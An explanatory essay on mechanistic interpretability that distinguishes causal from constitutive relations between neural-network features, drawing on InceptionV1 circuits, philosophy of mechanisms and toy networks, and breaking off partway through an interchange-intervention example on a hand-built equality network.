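# Causal and constitutive relations between internal features of neural networks

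## Features, circuits, and the difference between a cause and a part

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers look for features, which are properties that the network's internal activity encodes, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture or the harmfulness of a request. They also want to know how features relate, and often they first notice that two of them rise and fall together. In an image classifier, a feature for wheels and a feature for cars will both be high on many of the same photographs. The wheel feature may produce the car feature, or it may be part of the car feature, as the tens digit is part of a number. Or both may depend on something earlier in the network, with no direct link between them.

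Whether feature A is a cause of feature B or a part of it matters to anyone who wants to monitor or edit a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) includes both monitoring and editing among the field's goals. If A is one of several causes of B, monitoring only A will miss B whenever another cause produces it, and deleting A may leave B working. If A is a part of B, deleting A changes B itself and any other feature that A is part of.

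### Layers, directions and circuits

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers it outputs for a given input are its activations, and each entry in that list is a neuron.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. A transformer layer typically has two submodules, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*). The attention block contains several attention heads, which each move information from some token positions to others. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Both submodules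 add their output to the position's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any depth is a running total of everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. This running total is called the residual stream. A site is a particular layer at a particular token position, where a researcher can read or overwrite a value.

Many neurons respond to more than one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and because of them usually measure a feature along a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons, both with an activation of 5, and the direction's weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the feature's value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

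Finding the right direction takes an extra tool. One popular choice is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction, and each f is the activity of the corresponding unit, or latent. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total activity of the latents, and the activity penalty pushes most latents to zero on any one input. Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as correlational because the method finds regularities in recorded activations without intervening on the network.

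Olah and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a subgraph of a neural network whose nodes are neurons or directions in activation space, and whose edges are the weights that connect nodes in adjacent layers. Later work on language models uses the word more loosely for any set of components that together perform some task.

To test a proposed circuit, researchers intervene on a run. Ablation removes a value, by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces it with the value from another run. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example of patching: a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter swaps in the layer-5 activation from a run on "The Colosseum is in", then checks whether the answer moves from Paris to Rome. The usual way to score such a test is the indirect effect. Let m be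 some measure of the output (the probability of "Paris", say), x the input, and z the internal value in question, which is normally z₁:

indirect effect = m(x, with z = z₁) − m(x, with z overwritten by z₂)

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and change a network's smallest variables with perfect accuracy.

### Causes and parts

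In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, the philosophers Siegel and Craver (2023) give the example of Anna, who warms a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The heating is a cause of the pop because it came before it and led to it. Explaining why a gas expands when it gets warmer, however, involves the molecules that make up the gas, rather than an earlier event.

Unlike a constitutive relation, a causal relation can be interrupted. A sheet of cardboard between a hair dryer and a balloon keeps the air in the balloon cool by blocking the heat that travels between them. Nothing can block the link between the motion of the molecules and the temperature of the air, because once the molecules speed up, the air is already hotter.

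In a neural network, one feature is a cause of another if changing the first changes the second through the network's computation, along a route that an experimenter can block. The parts, or constituents, of a whole together determine its value without any further computation. The whole may be a feature, another variable or an entire mechanism.

That leaves some ambiguity in "part of", which has three different uses in work on networks.

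One use is for neurons that jointly encode a variable. In the two-neuron example above, raising the first neuron from 5 to 10 raises the feature's value from 7 to 10 at the same layer, before the network applies any more weights. Neither neuron needs to mean anything by itself, and both may help to encode other features.

"Part" can also mean a term in a sum that makes up a direction or a value. In the residual stream, for example, the vector that a head writes in layer 3 is still one term of the running total at layer 10. An MLP in layer 6 may also read that vector and write something in response. If it does, changing the head's output changes the layer-10 total both directly, by changing one of its terms, and indirectly, by changing what the MLP writes. The vector is therefore part of the layer-10 total, and the head's activity in layer 3 is also a cause of that total. Anyone asking whether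 the head is a cause or a part has to specify whether they mean its activity or the vector it writes.

"Part" can also mean a component of the mechanism for a behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) characterises a mechanism by the internal entities, activities and organisation that carry causal influence through a system. Siegel and Craver give the example of the kidney, which regulates the concentration of blood plasma using the glomeruli, the loop of Henle and other structures. Fluid flows from the glomeruli towards the loop of Henle, so one component acts causally on the next, and both are parts of the regulating mechanism. Similarly, one attention head can feed another in a later layer while both belong to the mechanism that completes a sentence. The earlier head is then both a cause of what the later head does and a part of the mechanism. Philosophers disagree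 about how to establish that something belongs to a mechanism, and they have proposed several criteria.

(The vocabulary doesn't help here. Mueller and colleagues note that in the literature on causality a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect, while interpretability researchers often use the word without that definition.)

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats a network as a complete causal graph, with neurons or heads as nodes and connections as causal edges. None of these edges represents a part–whole relation. Questions about parts come up only once researchers define something coarser than the nodes, such as a direction across many neurons or a mechanism across many heads. The part–whole relation is still a fact about the network, since the weights that make up a given direction are a matter of arithmetic. But it depends on which whole researchers have picked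 out, and the parts of a badly chosen whole will not be of interest.

### Wheels and cars in InceptionV1

The relation between a wheel and a car holds between the physical objects shown in the photograph, and it is different from all three of these relations. The best illustration is an old one from Olah and colleagues.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every location of the image. In a mid-to-late layer called mixed4c there is a neuron that detects cars. Its inputs include window features and wheel features from previous layers. The weights favour windows in the upper part of the grid and wheels in the lower part, which is how a car usually looks from the side. Schematically:

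car = ReLU(weights × windows above + weights × wheels below + other inputs)

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone.

By the definitions above, the wheel feature is a cause of the car feature, not a part of it. The two relations are easy to confuse because a wheel is a part of a car, and Olah and colleagues write of seeing "how a car is composed from wheels and windows". The wheel feature sits in an earlier layer and acts on the car neuron through weights, which an experimenter could set to zero to block that route. The formula allows the car neuron to fire while the wheel detectors are silent, if its other inputs are strong enough. Overwriting the car neuron leaves the wheel detectors unchanged, because the computation runs only forwards.

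In other circuits from the same essay, earlier features also feed later ones, but the things they detect are related in different ways. Over several layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two pathways inhibit each other, and both then excite neurons that respond to a dog head in either pose. A left-facing dog head is a kind of dog head, not a part of one. Detectors for small curves also feed detectors for circles, and a curve is a part of a circle. How two things are related in an image is therefore a poor guide to how their detectors are related in the network.

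The layer after InceptionV1's car detector contains an example of parthood. It has no pure car neuron, and the car feature is instead a direction across several neurons, most of which seem to be mainly dog detectors. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement superposition and suspect that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear together. These neurons are parts of the new car feature in the sense that they jointly encode it, while the car neuron in the previous layer, mixed4c, is its cause.

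The evidence comes mostly from reading the weights, which is better evidence than it may sound. The rule that takes one layer to the next is fully known, so you can use a positive weight from a wheel detector to predict what would happen if you turned the detector up and left the other inputs alone. But many of the connections in the essay pass through a narrow intermediate step, and the published weights were calculated by multiplying the two steps together and ignoring one ReLU between them. There is also a long tail of small weights that nobody has explained. For the dog-head circuit, the direct test of editing the weights and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted was still planned for a later article.

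Polysemantic neurons were the larger obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Later researchers returned to InceptionV1 with SAEs to get around this. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a boundary-detecting neuron with a preference for fur on one side appears to split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to trace circuits in the later layers, where the 2020 analysis had struggled, by intervening on activations instead of reading weights. The method ablates the activation vector most related to a feature, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks up the feature closest to it.

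### What observation and intervention can support

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The bottom rung is association, or whether A varies with B. The middle rung is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung is the counterfactual, or whether B would have been different on a particular input if A had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on a higher one.

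Their running example is refusal, the behaviour of a chat model that declines a request. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that one has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). On the top rung, one might find the change that would have produced a refusal on one specific prompt, but this establishes nothing about other prompts.

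Counterfactuals, the top rung, may be less out of reach in a network than Joshi and colleagues suggest. In medicine, nobody can give the same patient the other treatment at the same moment. But a network gives the same output every time if any randomness is held fixed, so an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one value changed. The remaining difficulty is their requirement that a counterfactual specify what else is held fixed. The experimenter must choose whether to let the later layers change in response or keep them as they were, and the two choices can give different answers.

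Correlation, the lowest rung of the causal ladder, can't distinguish a cause from a part. A wheel feature and a car feature would correlate if the first caused the second, if one were part of the other, or if both responded to something earlier, as a falling barometer and a coming storm both follow from air pressure. More data doesn't help, because even a perfect correlation is consistent with all three explanations. Accurately predicting one feature from the other doesn't help either. Joshi and colleagues describe a case in BERT, an early transformer, where a simple classifier could read parts of speech from the activations with over 97% accuracy. When researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

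Intervention can distinguish causation from a correlation produced by a common cause. Falling air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so destroying the barometer would not prevent the storm. Similarly, if features A and B are related only through an earlier shared cause, a clean ablation of A leaves B unchanged.

A successful ablation often can't distinguish a cause from a part. In the earlier example, two neurons are both at 5, and feature B equals 0.6 times the first neuron, A, plus 0.8 times the second. Ablating A lowers B from 7 to 4. In a different network, a neuron A, also at 5, feeds a neuron B in the next layer with a weight of 0.6, while other inputs contribute 4. Ablating A again lowers B from 7 to 4, but here A is a cause of B, whereas in the first network it is a part of B. The ladder doesn't help, because it sorts evidence about causes, and "changing A changes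 B" is also true of parts. To tell the networks apart, an experimenter has to know where A and B are and whether there is a connection between them to cut. Cutting the connection in the second network would let A vary without changing B, but the first network has no such connection.

Steering has the same problem in a form that is easier to overlook. Suppose the experimenter reads a feature as w · h, the activations h weighted by a direction w, and steers by adding α times another direction v. The reading becomes

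w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

Adding αv to the activations immediately changes a feature with direction w by α(w · v), unless v and w are perpendicular. This change comes from the overlap between the two directions, not from any computation by the network. An effect measured several layers later usually combines this overlap, carried forward by the residual stream, with whatever the intervening layers did with it. Joshi and colleagues add that a steering direction may blend several concepts, may be one of many that work equally well, and may exploit a shortcut that the network doesn't normally use. On their account, a steering result establishes a control handle, a way to change the model's behavior, but doesn't by itself establish that the model has an internal variable for, say, honesty.

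Failed interventions are also ambiguous. If either of two heads is enough to produce an output, ablating one does nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no role. Patching one into a run where both are missing restores the output, which could wrongly suggest that it alone is responsible. This is one reason to test both ways, adding the component where it was absent and removing it where it was present. Joshi and colleagues endorse this practice. Even together, the two tests don't show whether some other set of components could produce the same output.

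Published claims regularly go further than this evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that between 47% and 54% of the claims used wording that belongs on a higher rung than the method behind them. The range depends on whether phrases like "the circuit" count as claims of uniqueness or just as names. The percentages are only rough, because the language models that annotated the claims agreed only moderately on which rung the wording belonged to, and the fact-checking against the original papers covered just 43 claims. The study also didn't test whether the findings were wrong, only how they were worded. But papers use the verbs it flags, such as "encodes" and "mediates", to relate one feature to another, and a reader can't safely infer from the verb which relation the experiment tested.

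## Tests proposed for telling a part from a cause

Since 2007, philosophers of neuroscience have argued about which experiments can show that one thing is a part of another rather than a cause of it. They were thinking of brains and worms, but researchers can run a version of each test on a neural network. Toy networks are good for trying out the tests because the right answers are known in advance.

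Take two neurons in the same layer, with activations x₁ and x₂, and define two more quantities:

S = x₁ + x₂, read at the same site as the two neurons

Y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), computed by a neuron in the next layer

Let S be the sum of two activations, x₁ and x₂, and let Y be a unit in the next layer that equals S whenever S is positive. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3, both S and Y are 5, and raising x₁ by 1 raises both to 6. But x₁ is a part of S, because S is just that sum, and a cause of Y, because a layer of weights lies between them. A good test should distinguish these two relations.

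### Mutual manipulability

The best-known test comes from Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Craver counts a part as relevant to a whole's behaviour if changing either one changes the other. He called this mutual manipulability and based it on how neuroscientists pair their experiments. They stimulate or damage a brain region and watch how the animal performs (bottom-up), and they also have the animal perform a task while they record from the region (top-down). Causes usually act in one direction, so dependence in both directions suggests a relation other than causation.

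Craver also used the test to rule out candidate parts. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, cite his example of blood flow in the brain, which rises when people work on a cognitive task. Preventing the rise wouldn't stop anyone from doing the task, so Craver concluded that blood flow isn't part of the mechanism. The test would also rule out a feature that a researcher can decode from a network but whose removal changes nothing.

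In the toy network, the bottom-up half is easy to test. Raising x₁ from 2 to 6 raises S from 5 to 9. The top-down half is awkward because S is stored only in the two neurons, so an experimenter who wants to raise S by 4 has to choose which neurons to raise. Adding 4 to x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged, while adding 2 to each neuron changes x₁ as well. Whether changing S changes x₁ therefore depends on the experimenter's choice rather than on the network.

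This is a small case of a general objection from Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016). Craver had borrowed his notion of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. In Woodward's theory of causation, an intervention on X with respect to Y has to reach Y only through X. If it reached Y by another route, a change in Y would say nothing about whether X causes Y. The objection then takes four steps:

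1. A whole can't change its behaviour unless at least one of its parts changes too.
2. So anything that changes the whole also changes a part.
3. Wholes and their parts don't cause each other, so the change in the part didn't come through the whole. It came by a separate route.
4. Woodward's definition forbids the separate route, so no intervention on a whole can change its parts.

If parthood requires mutual manipulability, then nothing is a part of anything. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. A touch meant as an intervention on the plant's movement also releases potassium ions in certain cells, and that release is one of the things the movement consists of, so the touch is a common cause of both. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed because it reaches its target along more than one path.

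Bert Leuridan's solution is to accept that parts and wholes cause each other, in instantaneous loops. Few mechanists like this view. Woodward later relaxed his definition of an intervention so that intervening on a whole may also change the parts it depends on. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that, under this definition, parts and wholes cause each other, which contradicts the theory of mechanisms, where they are not causally related at all. They propose adding a time condition, under which X causes Y only if some intervention changes X before it changes Y.

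The time condition carries over well to networks, where "later" means "in a later layer". S changes together with x₁, and Y changes one layer later.

It doesn't solve the evidence problem, though. If every top-down experiment acts on both the whole and the part, they may change together only because of how the experimenter intervened. No single experiment of this kind can distinguish parthood from a common cause. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest looking at the entire run of experiments instead. If the whole and its supposed parts were related only through common causes, somebody should eventually find a way to change the whole without changing any of those parts. If nobody ever does, parthood is the best explanation.

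### Matched interlevel experiments

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich answer Craver's critics by arguing that a top-down experiment is an ordinary intervention on the input to a process, not an intervention on the whole. When a researcher taps a roundworm on the head and the worm backs away, the tap is the input, the backing away is the output, and the neurons in question lie in between.

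One proposal is that four conditions together are enough to show that a component belongs to a mechanism. The table gives each condition for a touch-sensitive neuron in the worm and for an attention head in a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

| Condition | In the worm | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Tap the worm while silencing the neuron: the worm's response changes or fails | Run the prompt with the attention head ablated: "Paris" becomes less likely |
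| Stimulation | Stimulate the neuron with no tap: the worm backs away | Patch the attention head's output into a run on a neutral prompt: "Paris" becomes more likely |
| Activation | Tap the worm and record: the neuron fires when the worm backs away | Run the prompt and record: the attention head is active when the model answers "Paris" |
| Matching | The firing that the experimenter blocks or induces is of the same kind as the firing after a tap, and in an overlapping range | The values that the experimenter removes or patches in are ones the attention head takes on ordinary prompts |

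Many steering experiments would have trouble meeting the matching condition. Craver and colleagues explain the condition with a neuron that fires faster when a hair brushes a worm's head. Extreme stimulation can kill this neuron. Brushing therefore affects firing, and firing can affect whether the neuron survives, but brushing the worm cannot kill the neuron because the two effects involve different ranges of firing. Likewise, adding a direction to a model's activations at ten times its usual strength may change the output through a mechanism that ordinary text never triggers.

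The four conditions assume that to be part of a mechanism is to lie causally between its input and its output. The test can miss parts that do lie there, and Craver and colleagues give two examples. The first is a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Pedalling is useless without it, but it doesn't respond to pedalling, and no way of stimulating it will move the bike. (A network's biases, the constants added at each neuron, are similar, since they stay the same on every input.) The second example is the kidneys. If one is removed, the other takes over, so the inhibition experiment shows no effect. Trained networks contain redundant heads that fail the inhibition test in the same way.

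Baumgartner and Casini reply that this turns constitution into causation. If the phenomenon is the relation between input and output, none of the three experiments changes it. A tap changes only the input. Changing the relation would require rewiring the worm's brain or, in a network, editing the weights. The experiments find intermediate causes, and there were already good methods for finding those.

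They also complain that the new test can't exclude anything, because it gives only a sufficient condition and a component that fails it may still be a part. Craver and colleagues say that the 2007 test was also meant only as a sufficient condition, and that it excluded a component only when both directions of manipulation failed. I don't think the blood-flow example fits that reading. Blood flow changes when the task begins, so only one direction fails, and the test should have left open whether blood flow is a part. Craver excluded it.

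Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample is more worrying in practice. A component can meet all four conditions without ever carrying anything from input to output. Suppose the input affects the component only in one context, and the component affects the output only in two others. If each experiment is run in a context where the effect it tests for occurs, every condition holds, but the input does not act through the component in any single context. In a language model, where the contexts are prompts, an attention head might read the subject only in long prompts and affect the answer only in short ones. It would pass if a researcher pooled results across prompts. They recommend a standard remedy from causal analysis, which is to keep the context fixed, block the other routes, and see whether changing the input still changes the output. In a network, this means using the same prompt throughout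 and freezing the other heads at their original values.

### No de-coupling

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, which they first published in 2017, turns the 2016 objection into a definition. If no one can change a whole without changing its parts, then perhaps that is what makes them its parts. A candidate is a part of the whole if it belongs to some set that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood:** the members of the set lie within the region of space and time that the whole occupies.
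- **Coupling:** every cause of the whole in the analysis is also a cause of at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality:** removing any member would break the coupling.
- **No de-coupling:** the coupling survives however many further causes of the whole researchers bring in.

In the toy network, the set {x₁, x₂} meets all four conditions for S. Both neurons are at the site where S is read, and any edit that changes the sum changes at least one of them. Neither can be dropped, because raising either one alone changes S. In an animal, only a long search that found no exceptions could support the last condition. Here it follows from arithmetic, since a sum can't change unless one of its terms does. The set fails that condition for Y, because an experimenter can overwrite Y with 9 and leave x₁ and x₂ at 2 and 3.

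Without the parthood condition, the test would wrongly count a sum as part of one of its own terms. Because x₁ = S − x₂, x₁ cannot change unless S or x₂ changes, so the set {S, x₂} meets the other three conditions for being the parts of x₁. The parthood condition excludes this set because S takes up two neurons and x₁ takes up one.

The no de-coupling theory also gives no reason to prefer neurons over other ways of dividing up a layer. The quantities x₁ + ½x₂ and ½x₂ also add up to S and meet all four conditions. A layer can be divided into its neurons or into a sparse autoencoder's directions, and the theory doesn't determine which division is more useful.

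### One clean hit, or two steps

In *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020) look for a single experiment that could replace the open-ended search. They call an intervention horizontally surgical if it directly changes at most one thing on each level below the whole, and any changes it makes to both the part and the whole happen at the same time.

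Their example is an amplifier with two transistors in series, each with a heat sink. Both heat sinks are inside the amplifier, and neither contributes to amplifying. The first warms up whenever the amplifier is working, but only because its transistor does, so its change isn't simultaneous with the change in amplification. The second is broken and disconnected. A hammer could smash it together with a transistor and stop the amplification, but that blow would hit two things on the same level.

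The proof that such an intervention is enough to establish parthood assumes that every change in a whole comes with a simultaneous change in at least one real constituent on each lower level, and that simultaneous changes don't cause one another. Suppose such an intervention directly changes one candidate and the whole changes at the same moment. If the candidate weren't a constituent, some real constituent on the same level would also have had to change. The intervention would then have changed two things on that level, which this kind of intervention doesn't do, so the candidate is a constituent.

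In a network, "at the same time" can mean "before the network applies any more weights". Raising x₁ alone changes S at once, which shows that x₁ is a part of S. Y changes only after the next layer has run, so the same edit doesn't show that x₁ is a part of Y. Patching a whole layer is equivalent to the hammer.

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, doubts that horizontally surgical interventions, which change only one thing per level, exist in real organisms. Several of the worm's neurons respond to a harsh touch in parallel, and each contains many ion channels that change shape together. Where the activities form a chain, an intervention on the first affects the later ones only through it. Kistler adds that real experiments change one thing and measure another a little later, so they detect causal relations.

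These objections are much weaker for a feature at a single site in a network. An experimenter can overwrite one neuron in any layer without changing its neighbours, and read the result before the next layer is computed. The objections are somewhat stronger when the whole is a mechanism spread over many layers, because most of the mechanism then changes only after the edited part does.

Kistler also criticises the idea that parts are whatever lies causally between input and output, because it allows only one level. In the toy network, x₁ and S both lie between the network's input and Y, and ablating either one changes Y. A researcher with only those results could draw the chain x₁ → S → Y, which treats x₁ as a cause of S instead of a part of it.

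His own proposal has two steps. Researchers first build a separate causal model for each candidate, using experiments that change or measure that candidate specifically. They then merge the models, using what they know about each variable, including where and when it occurs, to decide which links are causal and which are constitutive. For the toy network, the first step produces the models x₁ → Y, x₂ → Y and S → Y. The second step adds that S is at the same site as x₁ and x₂ and equals their sum, so S belongs above the two neurons in the diagram, not after them.

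This proposal may suit networks best because it explicitly relies on information that the experiments don't supply. Researchers have only patchy information of this kind about brains, but in a network they know every location exactly and know the formula for any direction they have defined.

### Independent fixability

Woodward holds that two variables can be cause and effect only if they are distinct. One mark of distinctness is independent fixability, which means that interventions can set the variables to every combination of their possible values.

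This condition applies to variables, not to things. Woodward points out in *Downward Causation and Levels* that ion channels are parts of a cell membrane, but the voltage across the membrane can still affect how the channels behave. Similarly, most current transformers rescale the residual-stream vector by its overall size before a submodule reads it, so one very large entry makes all the other entries smaller. The size of the vector is a property of the whole, and it causes the individual entries to change one step later.

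In the toy network, the obvious way to apply the condition is to check S against x₁, but this gives the wrong answer. An experimenter can get S = 9 with x₁ = 2 by setting x₂ to 7, or S = 5 with x₁ = 10 by setting x₂ to −5. Every combination of S and x₁ is possible, so the two look distinct, and since raising x₁ raises S, one would naturally conclude that x₁ causes S.

The mistake shows up only when x₂ joins the test:

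| Target values | Possible? |
|---|---|
| S = 9, x₁ = 2 | Yes, with x₂ = 7 |
| S = 9, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 | No, because 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Y = 9, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 | Yes, by overwriting Y |

The test has to include all of a feature's parts, which is difficult with real features. If a feature is a direction across 4,000 neurons, an experimenter can set the feature and any 3,999 of those neurons to any values by adjusting the remaining one. The constraint appears only when the test includes all 4,000 neurons, so a researcher who checks the feature against one neuron at a time will never find that any of them is a part.

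Two variables can fail the test of independent fixability without one being part of the other. For example, x₁ and 2x₁ can't be set independently because they are the same quantity on two scales. Craver and colleagues make a related point about Woodward's condition. They agree that a nerve impulse and its own rising phase can't vary independently, but say the deeper reason is that one is part of the other. If they are right, failing the test can show that two variables aren't cause and effect, but researchers need something else to determine how the variables are related.

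Woodward adds that a whole can be said to have effects of its own only if all or nearly all ways of giving it a certain value have the same effect. S can be 5 because the neurons are at 2 and 3, or at 5 and 0. Y is 5 either way, so S counts as a cause of Y. But if another neuron in the next layer takes input only from x₁, setting S to 5 has no definite effect on that neuron, because the effect depends on how the experimenter divided the 5 between the two neurons. Reports of steering experiments are ambiguous in the same way if they name the feature but not the vector that was added.

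### Values at different sites

In a feed-forward network, where computation runs only from earlier layers to later ones, no value at one site counts as part of a value at another under any of these tests. An experimenter can write any number at the earlier site, let the run continue, and write any number at the later one. Every combination is possible, so the two values are independently fixable. Overwriting the later value also breaks any coupling between them and leaves the earlier value unchanged, so mutual manipulability fails as well.

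A vector that an attention head writes to the residual stream in layer 3 is still part of the running total at layer 10, but an experimenter can delete it there without changing what the head did in layer 3.

Under the rule, a whole can also cover several sites. A feature's value at each token is part of its average over all the tokens in a prompt, because no one can fix the average and all the token values independently. A mechanism can likewise have components in many layers. In both cases, the whole includes the sites of its parts rather than being read at a separate site.

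These experiments create states the network would never reach by itself. In a normal run, Y is never 9 while x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 3, which is a good reason for caution about what the later layers do with such a state. But the experiments do show that x₁ and x₂ don't fix Y without further computation, because an experimenter can set Y independently of them. The matching condition can still limit each value to its ordinary range, even though the combination is new.

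### Features defined by their role

So far, every quantity has been defined only by numbers at a site. Researchers often define features by their causes or effects instead, and the tests become unreliable for those features.

Suppose someone defines a refusal feature as whatever internal state makes a chat model refuse. They find a direction that fits, switch it on, and keep it from reaching the later layers, and the model complies. The activations are the same however the feature is defined, but whether the feature was on depends on the definition. If the feature is the direction, it was on without a refusal, so the two are distinct and the first can cause the second. If the feature is whatever makes the model refuse, it was off, because nothing made the model refuse. Under that definition, no experiment could separate the feature from the refusal, so they would fail independent fixability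 even though they are many layers apart.

A softer definition, such as "the state that normally makes the model refuse", still applies in the blocked run. But it makes the general claim that the feature causes refusal true by definition, much like the claim that opium sends people to sleep because of its sleep-inducing power. Defining a feature by its causes creates the same problem. If researchers call a neuron a car detector because pictures of cars activate it, they report nothing new when they say that pictures of cars activate the car detector.

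The usual way to avoid this problem is to identify the feature by its direction and site first, then test its role. The drawback is that if a network represents refusal with different directions in different layers, it has several refusal features that share only a role. Mechanisms are harder to treat this way, because Craver and colleagues hold that every mechanism is defined by what it does. A mechanism's input and output are therefore part of its definition, and the open question is which components lie between them.

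Interpretability theorists have mostly settled on causal language. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes mechanisms in terms of causal influence, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* treats the whole network as a causal graph. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to say what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. In causal abstraction, a simple causal model predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed system. On this approach, explaining a network's behaviour by the computation it performs is a kind of causal explanation.

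The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that some explanations in computational neuroscience don't fit the mechanists' framework, because they work by showing that a computation is an efficient way to encode information. Baumgartner and Casini also disagree with a purely causal picture, because they regard constitution as a separate kind of explanation on a par with causation. The toy network contains both kinds. Y is 9 because S was 9 one layer earlier, which is a causal explanation. S was 9 because x₁ was 2 and x₂ was 7, which is a constitutive explanation, since there was no earlier event and no route to block.

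## An equality network: a variable encoded by a group of neurons

Psychologists test abstract reasoning with a task in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. Two circles match two squares, because the objects within each pair are the same. A circle with a star matches a square with a triangle, because the objects within each pair differ. But two circles don't match a square with a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but other primates have not yet shown that they can.

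The obvious algorithm first checks whether the two items in the first pair are the same (B₁), then whether the two items in the second pair are the same (B₂), and finally whether B₁ and B₂ agree (C). In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a neural network with hand-picked weights that follows this algorithm. The network is small enough to check every case on paper, so it is a good example of what it means for a variable to be made of neurons.

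### A network built by hand

Each object is a 0 or a 1, so an input is four numbers, x₁ to x₄. Two hidden layers of four neurons each come next:

| First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂) |
| h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) | g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) |
| h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃) | g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄) |

The output is

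y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means "same relation", and anything above 0 means "different relation".

The neurons h₁ and h₂ compare the first pair. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, both neurons are 0. If not, one neuron is 1 and the other is 0, and which neuron is 1 depends on which object is 1. The neurons h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair.

In the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second doesn't. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second is (1, 0, 1, 0), so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. That is above 0, so the answer is "different", which is correct.

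(At least one electronic text of the paper has +0.99 for the last two weights, which can't be right. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0) both pairs differ, so the relations match and y should be 0. The second hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 1), and with +0.99 the output would be 1.98. With −0.99 the sum is −1.98, which the ReLU turns into 0. The formula for a larger network of the same design in *Causal Abstraction* also subtracts these terms.)

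### Arrows and maps

Causal abstraction compares two causal models of the same system. Here the detailed model is the network, with thirteen neurons, and the simple model is the algorithm, with four inputs, B₁, B₂ and C. A map connects them by giving a value of each simple variable for values of some group of neurons. In this network the map for B₁ is:

B₁ = "same" if h₁ = h₂, and "different" otherwise

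The algorithm's arrow from B₁ to C stands for a causal relation. In the network, a change in h₁ and h₂ passes through two more layers of weights before it reaches y, and an experimenter could block it on the way.

The map specifies what B₁ consists of in this network. It isn't another arrow, and no weights come between the two neurons and B₁. Nothing can change B₁ without changing h₁ or h₂, as the no de-coupling criterion requires of parts. It's also impossible to set B₁ to "same" while holding the neurons at (1, 0), so B₁ and its two neurons aren't independently fixable. The relation is looser than the sums in earlier examples, though, because several states of the neurons give the same value of B₁. For example, going from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes both neurons but leaves B₁ at "different".

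The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions come out the same at both levels. That is, translating the network's state after an intervention must give the state that the algorithm reaches after the matching intervention. The usual way to check this is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 0, 1, 1). The answer is "different".
2. Run it on a source input, say (0, 0, 1, 0), and record h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.
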